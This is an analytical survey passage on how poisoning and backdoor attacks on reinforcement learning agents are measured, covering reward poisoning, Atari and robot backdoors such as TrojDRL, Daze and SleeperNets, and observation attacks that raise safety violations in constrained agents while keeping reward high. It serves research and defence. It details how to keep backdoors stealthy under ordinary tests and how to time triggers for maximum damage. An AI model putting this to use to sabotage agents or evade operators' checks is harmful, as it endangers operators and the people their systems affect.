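Some attackers only want the agent to do badly, so the natural measure of their success is the agent's true return after training. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) describe an attack by three numbers: the true value $V$ of the best policy the agent learns, the largest change $B$ to any single reward, and the number $C$ of corrupted steps. The attacker wants all three to be small. If the learner in the two-action example ends up choosing action B, the attack has $V = 0.5$, $B = 0.6$ and $C = 100$.

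Xu and colleagues assume an attacker who knows neither the learning algorithm nor how the environment works. On common control tasks, their attacks substantially lowered the performance of agents trained with DQN, PPO, SAC and other algorithms in most cases, while corrupting only a small share of training steps. They also found that flipping the sign of rewards, which earlier researchers had used to test a defence, is a weak attack. As with altered images, a small loss under a weak attack is little evidence of robustness.

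Scoring the best policy learned can understate the damage, because an operator who monitors training by the poisoned rewards may keep a worse one. In the two-action example, the poisoned rewards would favour B even if an earlier version of the agent had preferred A.

Whether an attack reaches its target policy doesn't determine how much it lowers the victim's return. If the attacker chooses a target that is nearly as good as the optimal policy, complete success does almost no damage. The bounds of Ma and colleagues suggest that such targets also have a low attack cost, since both bounds rise with the shortfall of the target action. A very low attack cost can therefore mean that the victim was fragile or that the attacker chose a nearly optimal target. Poisoning may also fail to reach the target and still leave the agent useless.

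Attackers can also exploit offline learners, which train on stored data and never test their policy during training. In *Universal Black-box Reward Poisoning Attack Against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024) look for good and bad policies that the data already cover, then alter the rewards so that the bad policies look good and the good ones look bad. They limit both the change to each record and the total change.

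*Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concerns coverage, which is how well the stored data represent the decisions a policy would make. An offline learner can't try an action to see what happens, so it has to guess the value of anything missing from its data. Whole sequences are much easier to lose than single decisions. Suppose a task takes ten right decisions in a row, and each appears in 90% of the stored episodes, independently of the others. Of 10,000 episodes, about 3,490 then contain the full sequence. If an attacker halves the frequency of each right decision to 45%, each is still common, but only three or four episodes contain all ten.

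The reward total in such a data set may look normal, and there is no target policy to compare with. The share of records altered is the best measure of attack cost, and the damage is best measured by running the resulting policy in the real environment or an untouched simulator and recording its true return.

### After the poisoning stops

If the operator freezes the policy after training, the damage lasts until someone retrains it on clean rewards. Damage from the offline attacks always lasts until then. An agent that keeps learning may recover, and the time it takes depends on how often it still tries the action it has learned to avoid.

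In the two-action example, the learner has an average of 0.4 for A from 100 tries when the attack ends. Each new try of A then earns 1.0. After $n$ new tries the average is $(40+n)/(100+n)$, which reaches B's 0.5 at $n=20$. A learner that picks A at random in 1% of rounds needs about 2,000 rounds for this and loses another 990 in true reward. Many learners explore less over time. If the chance of trying A falls in inverse proportion to the number of rounds played, 20 more tries take about 53,000 rounds and the learner loses about 26,500, more than five times the loss during the attack. A learner that has stopped exploring never recovers. The attacker doesn't need to change any more rewards to cause these later losses.

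Learners that give more weight to recent rewards recover from poisoning sooner. Zhang and colleagues' Q-learning agent gives each new reward a weight of 90%, so trying A once and receiving an unpoisoned reward would raise its estimate for A from 0.4 to 0.94 and end the damage. The same weighting also makes such an agent quick to poison, as shown by the adaptive attack that needed only 30 rounds.

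Recovery is harder when the good outcome is several steps away. Suppose a corridor has four cells and a reward at its right-hand end, and an agent has learned to move left in every cell but moves right by chance 5% of the time. It will move right four times in a row only once in 160,000 attempts on average, and until then it has no evidence that the reward has been restored.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues kept poisoning until the last episode, so their success rates describe agents still under attack. To measure persistence, a researcher would stop altering the rewards, let the agent keep learning, and record its true return until it matches that of an unattacked agent. The damage should include the true regret over this period, even though the attack cost is no longer rising.

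## Backdoored agents: normal scores and hidden control

An agent trained on poisoned rewards usually behaves badly whenever it acts, which gives its operator a chance to notice. A backdoor is a behaviour that the agent learns in training but shows only when it sees a particular pattern, called the trigger, such as a small square in the corner of the screen. Without the trigger, the agent plays normally and passes any ordinary test, so the operator has no chance to notice the backdoor.

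Describing a backdoored agent requires more than one number. The agent's return without the trigger, called the clean return, shows how well the backdoor is hidden. Measuring whether the backdoor works requires running the agent with the trigger present.

In *CS-GBA*, Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) show what goes wrong with only one of the two. They poisoned 5% of the recorded data from which a simulated one-legged robot, Hopper, learned to hop, and compared the result with BAFFLE, an older attack that poisoned 10%. The robot learned with CQL, an offline algorithm that lowers its value estimates for actions missing from its data. In the tests below, the trigger appeared at every tenth step.

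| Attack | Return without trigger | Return with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 2,000 | not given |
| BAFFLE | 951 | 29 |
| CS-GBA | 1,941 | 33 |

The two attacks do equally well on triggered return, but BAFFLE also halved the agent's return without the trigger. An operator would probably have discarded that agent.

Researchers should also take a third measurement, as a control, by showing the trigger to an unattacked agent. A patch on the screen might disturb any agent, for instance by covering something important.

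### TrojDRL's three measures

Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, turned these requirements into formulas. Let $\pi$ be a normally trained policy and $\pi^+$ the backdoored one, and let $J$ be the return without the trigger and $J_\delta$ the return with it. The attacker wants

$$|J(\pi)-J(\pi^+)|<\epsilon_1,\qquad J(\pi)-J_\delta(\pi^+)\ \text{as large as possible},\qquad |J(\pi)-J_\delta(\pi)|<\epsilon_2.$$

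The last condition is the control.

The trigger was a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in the top left corner of an Atari screen. The targeted attacks added it to as few as 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%, and set the reward in those states to +1 if the agent took the target action and −1 if it did not. The "strong" version also overrode the agent's actions during training, while the "weak" version changed only states and rewards. An untargeted version rewarded random actions whenever the trigger was present and needed more poisoned states.

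Kiourti and colleagues measured the results with the three metrics that Ilahi and colleagues later listed in their survey:

- For the performance gap, the difference in return from a normal agent, they showed the trigger in almost every frame. They left it out only briefly at the start and after each lost life so that the agent could restart the game.
- The percentage of target actions in triggered states was 99% to 100% for the targeted attacks in all the games.
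- For time to failure, they started at a random moment and counted the frames with the trigger until the agent lost a life.

The table gives the time to failure in Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play, and the number of frames the same agents survived without the trigger. The figure after each ± is the standard deviation.

| Agent | Frames until a life is lost, with trigger | Without trigger |
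|---|---|---|
| Strong targeted attack | 24 ± 12 | 660 ± 472 |
| Weak targeted attack | 26 ± 12 | 621 ± 463 |
| Untargeted attack | 20 ± 14 | 741 ± 549 |
| Normal agent | 723 ± 371 | 613 ± 364 |

The trigger shortens the backdoored agents' survival by a factor of about 24 to 37, far too much to be chance. The other differences in the table mean little because single trials vary so widely. For example, the normal agent lasted 110 frames longer with the trigger than without it, but a difference of that size would need about 90 trials per condition to reach two standard errors.

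The three low figures are also close to the lowest that any attack on the paddle could produce. Kiourti and colleagues note that about 20 frames pass between the ball's contacts with the paddle, so these agents miss the ball almost as soon as it comes down. Time to failure therefore depends on the speed of the game as well as the attack, and can't be compared between games.

Its advantage is that it doesn't need a target action. The untargeted attack had no target action to count, yet the agent lost a life as quickly under it as under the other attacks.

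### From buttons to joints

An Atari agent presses one of a few buttons, so it either takes the target action or doesn't. A robot's action is a list of forces, and it will almost never match a target exactly. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, therefore define the attack success rate (ASR) separately for the two cases. With $\delta(s)$ as the state $s$ with the trigger added and $a^+$ as the target action,

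$$\text{ASR}_{\text{discrete}}=\mathbb E_{s}\big[\pi^+(a^+\mid\delta(s))\big],\qquad \text{ASR}_{\text{continuous}}=\mathbb E_{s}\Big[\mathbf 1\big[\lVert a^+-\pi^+(\delta(s))\rVert_\infty\le\tau\big]\Big].$$

For discrete actions, this is the percentage of target actions under a new name. For continuous actions, an attempt succeeds if no component of the action is further than $\tau$ from the target, and Rathbun and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.2. They measure stealth by the benign return, which is the clean return:

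$$\text{BR}=\mathbb E_{s_0}\big[V^{\pi^+}(s_0)\big],$$

computed in the original environment $M$ from its starting states $s_0$.

The Daze attack works through a malicious simulator and needs no access to the rewards. The simulator occasionally shows the trigger during training. If the agent doesn't respond with the target action, the simulator carries out random actions for several steps instead of the agent's own. Random actions usually earn little reward, so the agent learns that it earns more by obeying the trigger. Rathbun and colleagues compared Daze with TrojDRL and with SleeperNets, a 2024 attack that rewrites the rewards in the agent's stored experience.

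On four Atari games, SleeperNets always reached a 100% success rate, while Daze reached between 97.6% and 99.9% and TrojDRL between 88.2% and 98.6%. The clean returns under Daze were at most 6% below those of unpoisoned agents. In Frogger they were 26% higher, which shows a weakness in the usual definition of stealth. Rathbun and colleagues, like Kiourti and colleagues, define it by the absolute difference between the two returns, so an agent that plays better than expected counts as badly hidden, even though few buyers would object to better play.

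The attacks differed much more on simulated robots. Each cell below gives the success rate, then the clean return. HalfCheetah is the running robot from the reward-poisoning tests, and Reacher is an arm that moves its tip to a target.

| | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | –, 1,736 | –, 2,085 | –, −5.4 |
| Daze | 92.4%, 1,628 | 94.1%, 2,322 | 98.5%, −5.1 |
| TrojDRL, adapted | 20.3%, 604 | 25.6%, 985 | 65.5%, −15.8 |
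| SleeperNets, adapted | 3.3%, 1,511 | 7.5%, 1,932 | 0.0%, −5.3 |

Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt the two older attacks to continuous actions themselves, and they say better adaptations may be possible. The low rates are therefore weak evidence against reward poisoning in general.

The clean returns also vary widely between training runs. Rathbun and colleagues tested Daze on Hopper twice with the same settings, using five training seeds each time. The average clean return was 2,322 in one test and 1,926 in the other, compared with 2,085 for the unpoisoned agents. With this much variation, a stealth test on Hopper could easily miss a 10% loss in clean return.

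In a simulated road crossing, one of two tasks that the researchers later moved to physical robots, the adapted SleeperNets attack had a success rate of 99.8%. But the clean return fell from 238 to 159, with a standard deviation of 138, so some training runs probably produced normal drivers and others useless ones. An attacker with only one chance to poison a victim would want to know how often each happens.

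### How the tolerance decides what counts

In the three standard robot tasks, the force on each joint lies between −1 and 1, and the attacker's target is −1 for every joint. With a tolerance of 0.2, an action matches the target only if the forces on all joints are between −1 and −0.8 at the same time.

Suppose that a backdoored robot only roughly obeys the trigger, so that each joint misses the target by a random amount between 0 and 0.4, independently of the others. Its success rate then depends on the tolerance and on the number of joints:

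| Tolerance τ | 1 joint | 3 joints (Hopper) | 6 joints (HalfCheetah) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25% | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 0.3 | 75% | 42% | 18% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each joint is equally accurate throughout the table. For HalfCheetah, the reported result would be almost complete failure at a tolerance of 0.2 and perfect success at 0.4.

The 7.5% for SleeperNets on Hopper could therefore come from an agent that ignores the trigger or from one that nearly obeys it. The average distance from the target would distinguish the two cases. Rathbun and colleagues use that distance to define the attacker's aim but report the success rate. The right tolerance also depends on the consequences of the agent's actions. If forces of −0.7 make the robot fall as surely as forces of −1, a tolerance of 0.2 is too strict.

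### A driver cloned from poisoned recordings

Backdoors also work on policies that learn without rewards. In behavioural cloning, a network learns from recordings to predict what an expert would do in each situation. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) attacked a driver cloned from a trained reinforcement learning agent in a car racing game with five actions.

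The attackers added a 3-by-3-pixel red square to some of the frames in which the expert accelerated, and did not change the recorded actions. Every poisoned record still pairs a real situation with the expert's real action, so someone checking the actions for errors would find none. But the network learns to associate the red square with accelerating.

Poisoning 5% of the acceleration frames, or 2.31% of all the data, gave the attacker nearly total control. Ten policies trained on the poisoned data accelerated in 96.5% of the frames that contained the square. Policies trained on clean data accelerated in 30.8%, so almost a third of the apparent success would have occurred without an attack. Without the trigger, the poisoned policies earned a mean reward of 839, compared with 841 for the clean policies.

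Kalra and colleagues then poisoned a growing share of the acceleration frames. The mean reward stayed largely stable until they had poisoned 70% to 80% of these frames, or roughly a third of the whole data set. It collapsed at 100% because, when every example of acceleration contains a red square, the network does not learn to accelerate without one, and the car hardly moves. Between 5% and 70%, the attacker has nearly full control, and the attack can't be detected from the ordinary score.

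### One name for different quantities

Kalra and colleagues call their measure the backdoor control rate, although it is the same quantity as the attack success rate for discrete actions. The extra name is a nuisance, but using the same name for different quantities can mislead readers.

Two papers from the summer of 2025 report an "attack effectiveness rate". Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, define it as the average drop in return when the trigger appears, compared with a benign episode. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* compares a poisoned agent with a clean one:

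$$\text{AER}=\frac{R_{\text{clean}}-R'_{\text{poisoned}}}{R_{\text{clean}}}.$$

The attack has no trigger, although the accompanying text places the poisoned agent in a "trigger environment". It removes rare sequences of decisions from the training data, and the resulting agent performs badly all the time. The paper reports that poisoning 1% of the data lowered a walking robot's return from 3,132 to 438, an 86% loss that is both lasting and visible.

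We can apply both definitions to the Hopper results of Zhao and colleagues. We take 2,000 as the return of an unpoisoned agent and "benign episode" to mean one in which the same agent sees no trigger.

| Definition | BAFFLE | CS-GBA |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in the poisoned agent's return when the trigger appears | 97% | 98% |
| Gap between the unpoisoned and poisoned agents, without a trigger | 52% | 3% |

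An attacker planting a backdoor wants a high percentage in the top row and a low one in the bottom row. A rate of 90% is therefore excellent for the attacker under the first definition but a sign of failure under the second.

Other terms are also unreliable. Vyas and colleagues report "clean data accuracy", a term from image classification, but their figure is a ratio of returns. Zhao and colleagues claim "high attack success rates" in their abstract, although both of their metrics are returns and they don't count target actions. The 1% "poisoning rate" for Daze on robots includes only the steps with a trigger. On HalfCheetah, the simulator replaced the agent's actions in another 2% of steps, a figure that Rathbun and colleagues report separately.

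Even when the definitions agree, results for the same attack can differ widely. For TrojDRL on Breakout, Rathbun and colleagues found a success rate of 98.5%, in line with the original study, while Vyas and colleagues found 26.9%. Breakout has four actions, so choosing at random would give 25%. Rathbun and colleagues poisoned 0.3% of the training steps, twelve times the share in the original targeted attack, and used a larger trigger and a different learning algorithm. The two groups may have built rather different attacks under the same name, and neither success rate can be used without its set-up.

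### Is a forced action damage?

An attack success rate measures how often the agent takes the action the attacker chose. Whether that action is harmful depends on the situation, since accelerating on a straight road is usually what a racing driver should do anyway.

As with reward poisoning, an attack that gives more control over the agent does not necessarily cause a larger loss of return. Vyas and colleagues compared TrojDRL in Space Invaders with their own attack, InfrectroRL, which edits the weights of a trained network. InfrectroRL's success rate was 100% and TrojDRL's was 26.8%, but they reduced the return by almost the same amount, 73.4% and 72.6% respectively.

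Cui, Han and colleagues, in *BadRL*, a 2024 paper, argue that the success rate alone can't measure success in reinforcement learning, because one wrong action may lead to a bad state and a long series of losses. They define the attack value of a state as

$$V_A(s)=Q^*(s,\pi^*(s))-Q^*(s,a^+),$$

which is what the agent loses by taking the target action once and acting optimally afterwards. This is the advantage from the performance difference lemma with its sign changed and the optimal policy as the baseline. Cui and colleagues estimate it in a simulator and insert the trigger only in states where it is high. They report that poisoning 0.003% of training steps was enough, about an eighth of TrojDRL's share.

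Kalra and colleagues showed that the damage depends heavily on when the trigger appears. They allowed 100 triggers per drive and used the same red square and similarly poisoned drivers each time. Triggers at random moments lowered the mean reward only from 833 to 795. Many of them probably changed nothing because the car was already accelerating. They then waited for moments when the network was almost certain of its action and that action was something other than accelerating, much as Lin and colleagues had done in Pong. The mean reward fell to −4,732.

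That last figure has a standard error of 1,179 over 100 drives, which implies a standard deviation of nearly 12,000, so a minority of extremely bad drives must account for much of the average. The game normally deducts a small amount for every frame, and a car stuck off the track may have kept losing points. The share of drives that ended off the track would be easier to interpret. Still, the direction of the result is clear, and the less conspicuous grey-noise trigger had a smaller effect in the same direction, with a mean reward of 842 at random moments and 577 at chosen ones.

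All this suggests that we should ignore the success rate and measure the return. But the triggered return has a problem of its own, which is that it depends on how often and when the trigger appears. Zhao and colleagues tested one poisoned walking robot on several schedules:

| When the trigger appears | Return | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3,430 | – |
| Every 50 steps | 3,176 | 7% |
| Every 20 steps | 3,166 | 8% |
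| Every 10 steps | 452 | 87% |
| 5 steps in a row, once | 1,973 | 42% |
| 20 steps in a row, once | 1,791 | 48% |

Five triggers in a row did far more harm than up to 50 spread over an episode of 1,000 steps, presumably because the robot can recover from one bad step but not from several in a row. Each of these losses was measured with only one way of using the backdoor, so, like the Atari losses, it is only a lower bound on the damage the backdoor could do.

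The success rate doesn't depend on a schedule in this way, and it can be used for cloned policies because it needs no reward function. It also fits how people usually think about security, where a system is compromised once an attacker can control it, even if the attacker hasn't done any damage yet.

The disagreement is mostly about who chooses when the trigger appears. Let $p(s)$ be the probability that the agent obeys the trigger in state $s$. If the agent otherwise acts optimally, showing the trigger once in that state reduces its return by $p(s)\,V_A(s)$ on average. The success rate averages $p(s)$ and, like policy deviation, doesn't measure the size of the loss. For example, nine of the ten decisions made by the robot at the road crossing are harmless, but going at the crossing reduces its return by 101. Suppose the robot normally always stops, the target action is to go, and the attacker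 can show the trigger once per episode.

| Where the robot obeys the trigger | Success rate | Average loss at a random moment | Loss at the worst moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 100% | 10.1 | 101 |
| Everywhere except the crossing | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Only at the crossing | 10% | 10.1 | 101 |

A backdoor that works 10% of the time can kill somebody here, even though one that works 90% of the time is harmless. Taking the target action is therefore evidence of control, but not damage in itself. The evidence is strongest when the success rate is very close to 100%, because then hardly any dangerous states can be exceptions. Daze's success rate on HalfCheetah was 92.4%, so in 7.6% of the tested states the robot did not match the target action closely enough to count as a success. Those failures protect the robot only to the extent that the target action would have made it fall in those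 states.

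## Locomotion robots with safety limits: reward rises while violations rise

An attack that makes a walking robot fall lowers its return because the robot stops earning reward, but an attack that makes a robot drive too fast may raise its return because the robot covers more ground. To catch speeding and similar dangers, designers often count safety violations separately. Each step on which the robot breaks a safety rule adds to its constraint cost, and the robot is trained to earn as much reward as possible while keeping that cost within a limit. An attack on such an agent can change the reward, the cost or both, and the change in one does not reliably predict the change in the other.

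### Earning more by breaking the limit

Researchers call this constrained, or safe, reinforcement learning. If $J_r(\pi)$ is a policy's expected total reward, $J_c(\pi)$ its expected total cost and $\kappa$ the limit, the task is

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le\kappa.$$

The limit applies to the average over episodes, so an agent may break the rules badly in a few episodes if it behaves well in the rest. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes this type of constraint as the most common, and a rule that must hold at every step as the strictest.

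Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, call a policy tempting if it earns more reward than the best policy that stays within the safety limit. Every tempting policy therefore breaks the limit, because no policy within the limit earns more than the best one.

Suppose that the robot with ten decisions now earns 3 instead of −100 for going at the crossing, because it arrives sooner, and that the designer records the danger as a constraint cost of 1. A robot that goes with probability $p$ then has an expected return of $10+2p$ and an expected cost of $p$. If the limit on expected cost is 0.1, the best permitted policy goes in one episode out of ten and has an expected return of 10.2. Any policy with a higher expected return must go more often, which breaks the limit.

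An attacker can therefore make an agent unsafe by raising its reward, without knowing the safety rule. If the original policy was optimal within the limit, any observation attack that raises its reward produces a tempting policy, whose cost must exceed the limit. In the example, an attack that makes the robot always go raises the return from 10.2 to 12 and the cost from 0.1 to 1.

The argument fails if the victim's policy wasn't optimal. A robot that never goes at the crossing earns 10, and an attack could raise this to 10.1 while raising the cost only to 0.05, half the limit. Liu and colleagues saw something similar with a simulated car that they had trained to withstand attacks. An attack raised its reward from 498 to 552, but its cost was only 0.04, against a limit of 5. An ordinary car earned 561 within the same limit, so a reward of 552 doesn't require exceeding it.

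An optimal policy also has no safety margin, at least if the agent may choose randomly between policies at the start of each episode. If the policy's expected cost were below the limit, the agent could follow a tempting policy in a few episodes, earn more reward and still stay within the limit.

### Separate measures for violations and stealth

With $\tilde\pi$ as the attacked policy, Liu and colleagues define effectiveness $E$ and reward stealth $S$ as

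$$E=J_c(\tilde\pi)-J_c(\pi),\qquad S=J_r(\tilde\pi)-J_r(\pi).$$

An attack is effective if $E>0$ and stealthy if $S\ge 0$. By this definition, an attack that raises the cost from 0.1 to 0.2 is effective even if the limit is 5, so papers should report the cost along with $E$.

$S$ is the negative of the value loss. It penalizes only a fall in return, whereas the stealth measures for backdoors penalize any difference from the normal return. Liu and colleagues argue that operators usually set an alarm for poor performance and would find it hard to define suspiciously good performance.

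One attack is designed to maximise the agent's reward, and another to maximise its constraint cost. At each step, the attacker searches the permitted range of false observations for the one that leads the agent to take the action with the highest estimated future reward or cost. The estimates assume the agent will behave normally afterwards, so both attacks are myopic in the same way as many attacks on Atari agents.

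### Six tasks with a car, a drone and an ant

The victims were a simulated car, drone and four-legged "ant", trained with PPO-Lagrangian. This version of PPO subtracts a weighted cost from the reward and adjusts the weight during training. In the Run tasks, the robot earns reward for distance and incurs cost if it leaves a corridor or exceeds a speed limit. In the Circle tasks, it earns reward for following a large circle and incurs cost if it leaves a safe zone that is too narrow to contain the whole circle.

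Liu and colleagues trained five agents per task from different random seeds and ran each for 50 episodes per attack. The attacks could change each input value by at most 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the other robots. Each table cell gives the mean reward, then the mean cost. The deviation attack, by Zhang and colleagues, changes the agent's action probabilities as much as possible.

| Task | No attack | Random noise | Maximum deviation | Maximum cost | Maximum reward |
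|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561, 0.2 | 553, 16.7 | 501, 0.0 | 625, 184.0 | 625, 184.1 |
| Drone-Run | 346, 0.0 | 347, 20.5 | 351, 48.3 | 340, 79.0 | 359, 78.8 |
| Ant-Run | 703, 1.3 | 700, 2.2 | 692, 7.1 | 693, 65.6 | 714, 120.7 |
| Car-Circle | 447, 1.3 | 404, 29.6 | 181, 4.9 | 248, 38.6 | 296, 89.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 707, 4.6 | 659, 14.3 | 265, 42.0 | 153, 24.1 | 122, 20.0 |
| Ant-Circle | 187, 4.5 | 184, 4.9 | 178, 4.9 | 186, 67.4 | 232, 80.6 |

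The Car-Run results follow the theory closely. The maximum-reward attack raised the reward from 560.86 to 625.12 and the cost from 0.16 to 184.08. An episode has 200 steps, so the car went from almost never breaking a rule to breaking one on about 92% of steps. The value loss was about −64, so by that measure the attack improved the car's performance.

An operator might still notice this attack. The unattacked car's reward had a standard deviation of only 1.09, so an alarm for unusually high reward would have caught the gain of 64 at once.

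In Drone-Circle, the same attack was designed to raise the reward but cut it by 83%, from 706.94 to 121.85, while the cost rose from 4.55 to 20.01. The reward also fell by a third in Car-Circle, so the attack was stealthy in only four of the six tasks. The theory doesn't guarantee violations when the reward falls, but the cost still rose well above the limit in both tasks.

The maximum-cost attack also failed to find the maximum cost in Ant-Run, Car-Circle and Ant-Circle, where the attack that ignored the safety rule caused more violations. Liu and colleagues think the results depend heavily on how well the attacker's networks estimate future reward and cost. Cost may be harder to estimate than reward, because a well-trained agent provides few examples of violations.

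### Large deviations, large losses and few violations

The deviation attack reduced the reward in Car-Circle by 59%, but the mean cost was 4.91, just within the limit. Random noise reduced the reward by only 10% but brought the cost to 29.56. In Car-Run, the deviation attack lowered the cost from 0.16 to 0.04. Liu and colleagues suggest that a badly performing agent may also stay away from risky regions.

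The performance difference lemma explains this if we replace rewards with costs. The deviation attack ignores how much each changed action adds to future violations, so it may make most of its changes in states where no action leads to a violation. Liu and colleagues tried a modified version that acts only in the roughly 10% of states with the highest estimated future cost. In Car-Circle, it raised the cost to 21.85, more than four times as much as the full deviation attack, and reduced the reward by only 9%.

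Deviation attacks can still be dangerous. The unmodified attack raised the cost to 48.3 in Drone-Run and 42.04 in Drone-Circle, where it did more harm than either of the new attacks. It also raised the cost to 103.52 for Car-Circle agents trained with random noise. A deviation attack that causes no violations is therefore only weak evidence that an agent is safe, and success against one agent is weak evidence that the attack will succeed against another.

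Attacks that minimise the reward give the clearest evidence that lost reward and harm differ. In four tasks, such an attack reduced the ordinary agents' rewards by between 65 and 180 points, but the mean cost was never above 1.17. In Car-Run, the reward fell by 65, almost exactly as much as it rose under the maximum-reward attack. The car had no recorded violations under the reward-minimising attack, which has a positive value loss, but it committed violations for nearly the whole episode under the maximum-reward attack, which has a negative one.

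### When a crash lowers the cost

Drone-Circle also shows that adding up violations over an episode can understate the damage from an attack that ends episodes early. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attacked policies that Liu and colleagues had released. As they allowed larger alterations in this task, the share of steps on which the drone violated the safety rule rose from 9.2% to 26.4%. But the share of episodes that ended early also rose, from 4% to 94%, and cost stops accumulating when an episode ends. The mean cost per episode fell from 54.8 to 43.2 when Fan and colleagues doubled the limit on alterations from 0.05 to 0.1.

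This may explain the modest cost of 20.01 in the original experiment, for which Liu and colleagues don't report episode lengths. If the attacked drone earned reward at its normal rate until its flight ended, it would have flown for about 52 of 300 steps, and a cost of 20 would mean violations on 39% of those steps, compared with 1.5% before the attack. This estimate is rough, since the drone may instead have flown badly for longer.

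Fan and colleagues recommend reporting the cost per episode, the violation rate per step and the share of episodes that end early. In a test on a physical robot, they also counted as violations all the steps the robot missed because it had left the track and could no longer drive. This prevents an early crash from improving the safety result.

Their attacker has no access to the victim's network. It uses 20 recordings of safe behaviour to learn which situations a safe agent avoids, trains a substitute agent, and computes false observations that would push the substitute towards those situations. On four tasks from the same benchmark and one driving task, this attack caused more violations than both the maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks in 7 of 15 conditions. The costs in the table above are therefore lower bounds on what an attacker could achieve.

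In Drone-Run, allowing the attack to make larger alterations raised the reward from 829 to 964 and the cost, which measures safety violations, from 8.68 to 256.14. Without an attack, the drone earned a reward of 1,137. An operator watching only the reward would have noticed a problem in both cases, but would have judged the attack with about 30 times as many violations to be milder.

### Defences that protect the reward

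Zhang and colleagues' penalty on policy deviation, which makes ordinary agents more robust, protected the reward of safe agents in Car-Circle but did not reduce their violations under attack. Safe agents trained with the penalty earned a reward of 436 without an attack and 469 under the maximum-reward attack, while those trained without it fell from 447 to 296. Under the same attack, the safety cost was 94.19 with the penalty, slightly worse than the 89.23 without it. Under the maximum-cost attack, it was 126.3 with the penalty and 38.56 without it.

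Liu and colleagues had more success with adversarial training, in which the agent learns while the maximum-cost or maximum-reward attack alters its observations. In Car-Circle, training against the maximum-reward attack reduced the cost under that attack to 1.66, but the agents earned 39% less reward when nobody attacked them.

Fan and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the two defences. The table gives the mean cost under each group's attack, with the largest permitted alteration in brackets.

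| Task and attack | No defence | Deviation penalty | Training against the maximum-cost attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Circle, maximum reward (0.05) | 89.2 | 94.2 | 9.0 |
| Car-Circle, Fan and colleagues (0.10) | 96.8 | 56.1 | 65.1 |
| Drone-Circle, maximum reward (0.025) | 20.0 | 20.4 | 11.2 |
| Drone-Circle, Fan and colleagues (0.10) | 43.2 | 15.3 | 43.2 |
| Drone-Run, maximum reward (0.025) | 78.8 | 42.8 | 13.5 |
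| Drone-Run, Fan and colleagues (0.10) | 65.6 | 28.6 | 108.2 |

Under the newer attack, the deviation penalty did better than adversarial training in all three tasks. A version that calculates the penalty with the maximum-cost attack did better still. Its cost in Car-Circle was 0.8, whereas Liu and colleagues had measured a cost of 88 in that task under the maximum-reward attack.

The two sets of results are not strictly comparable, because Fan and colleagues allowed alterations two to four times as large as those the agents had trained against and tested one network per defence instead of five. Their results show that adversarial training can fail against larger or unfamiliar attacks. The basic version of the deviation penalty still left the cost far above 5 in every task, so the results don't establish that the penalty makes an agent safe.

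### Attacks with a different aim

*TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduces an attack designed to lower the reward and raise the cost together, with alterations that may grow during an episode. The paper calls this the worst case, but it can raise the cost much less than an attack aimed only at cost. Against an ordinary agent in the paper's version of Car-Run, it caused a cost of 30.78, while the maximum-cost attack caused 282. Speeding raises the car's reward as well as its cost, so an attacker who also wants to lower the reward has a reason to slow the car down.

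In Ball-Run, where the robot is a rolling ball, the order was reversed, with a cost of 241.54 under the combined attack and 10.59 under the maximum-cost attack. Training against the maximum-cost attack gave incomplete protection, as the trained agents' cost was 4.58 under that attack but 29.32 under the combined one. Liu and colleagues had proved that an agent within its limit under the true maximum-cost attack is safe against every other attack of the same size, but the practical version of the attack only approximates the true maximum.

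The headline figures for the defence proposed by Xu and colleagues are hard to interpret. They report that it reduces the cost in Car-Run by up to 19,077.78%, although no cost can fall by more than 100%. They divided the difference between 34.52 and 0.18, the defended agent's mean cost, by 0.18. If the defended agent's cost had been 0.36, which is within one standard deviation of the reported mean, the figure would have been about half as large, even though the defence would have avoided practically the same number of violations.

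Their agent also earned a higher reward in Car-Run under the combined attack (900) than without an attack (760). They credit the defence, but the attack was supposed to lower the reward, so it may just have been a poor attack on this agent.

Backdoors can also target the safety constraint. In *PNAct*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained backdoored agents whose task was to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. The trigger was a particular arrangement of five vases. They count a backdoor as effective if the cost with the trigger is above both the limit and the cost without it. They count it as stealthy if the trigger doesn't lower the reward and the agent stays within the limit when the trigger is absent. Of the 45 backdoored agents, 40 had backdoors that were both effective and stealthy.

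Tiny differences can decide whether an agent meets these yes-or-no conditions. The limit was 25, so an agent with a mean triggered cost of 25.25 passed the effectiveness test and another with 24.71 failed. Each mean comes from 100 episodes with a spread of about 30. If that spread is a standard deviation, as it seems to be, the standard error is about 3 and the two results are statistically indistinguishable.

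The test should also include agents without a backdoor as a control, as Kiourti and colleagues did for ordinary backdoors. One such agent had a mean cost of 28.23 with the vases in random positions and 31.43 with the trigger arrangement, so it would count as having an effective backdoor. The stealth condition would exclude it, because it was already over the limit without the trigger and its reward fell slightly, from 22.48 to 22.22, when the trigger appeared. A backdoored agent trained from the same type of safe policy is much better evidence of an attack, because its mean cost rose from 24.9 to 48.1.

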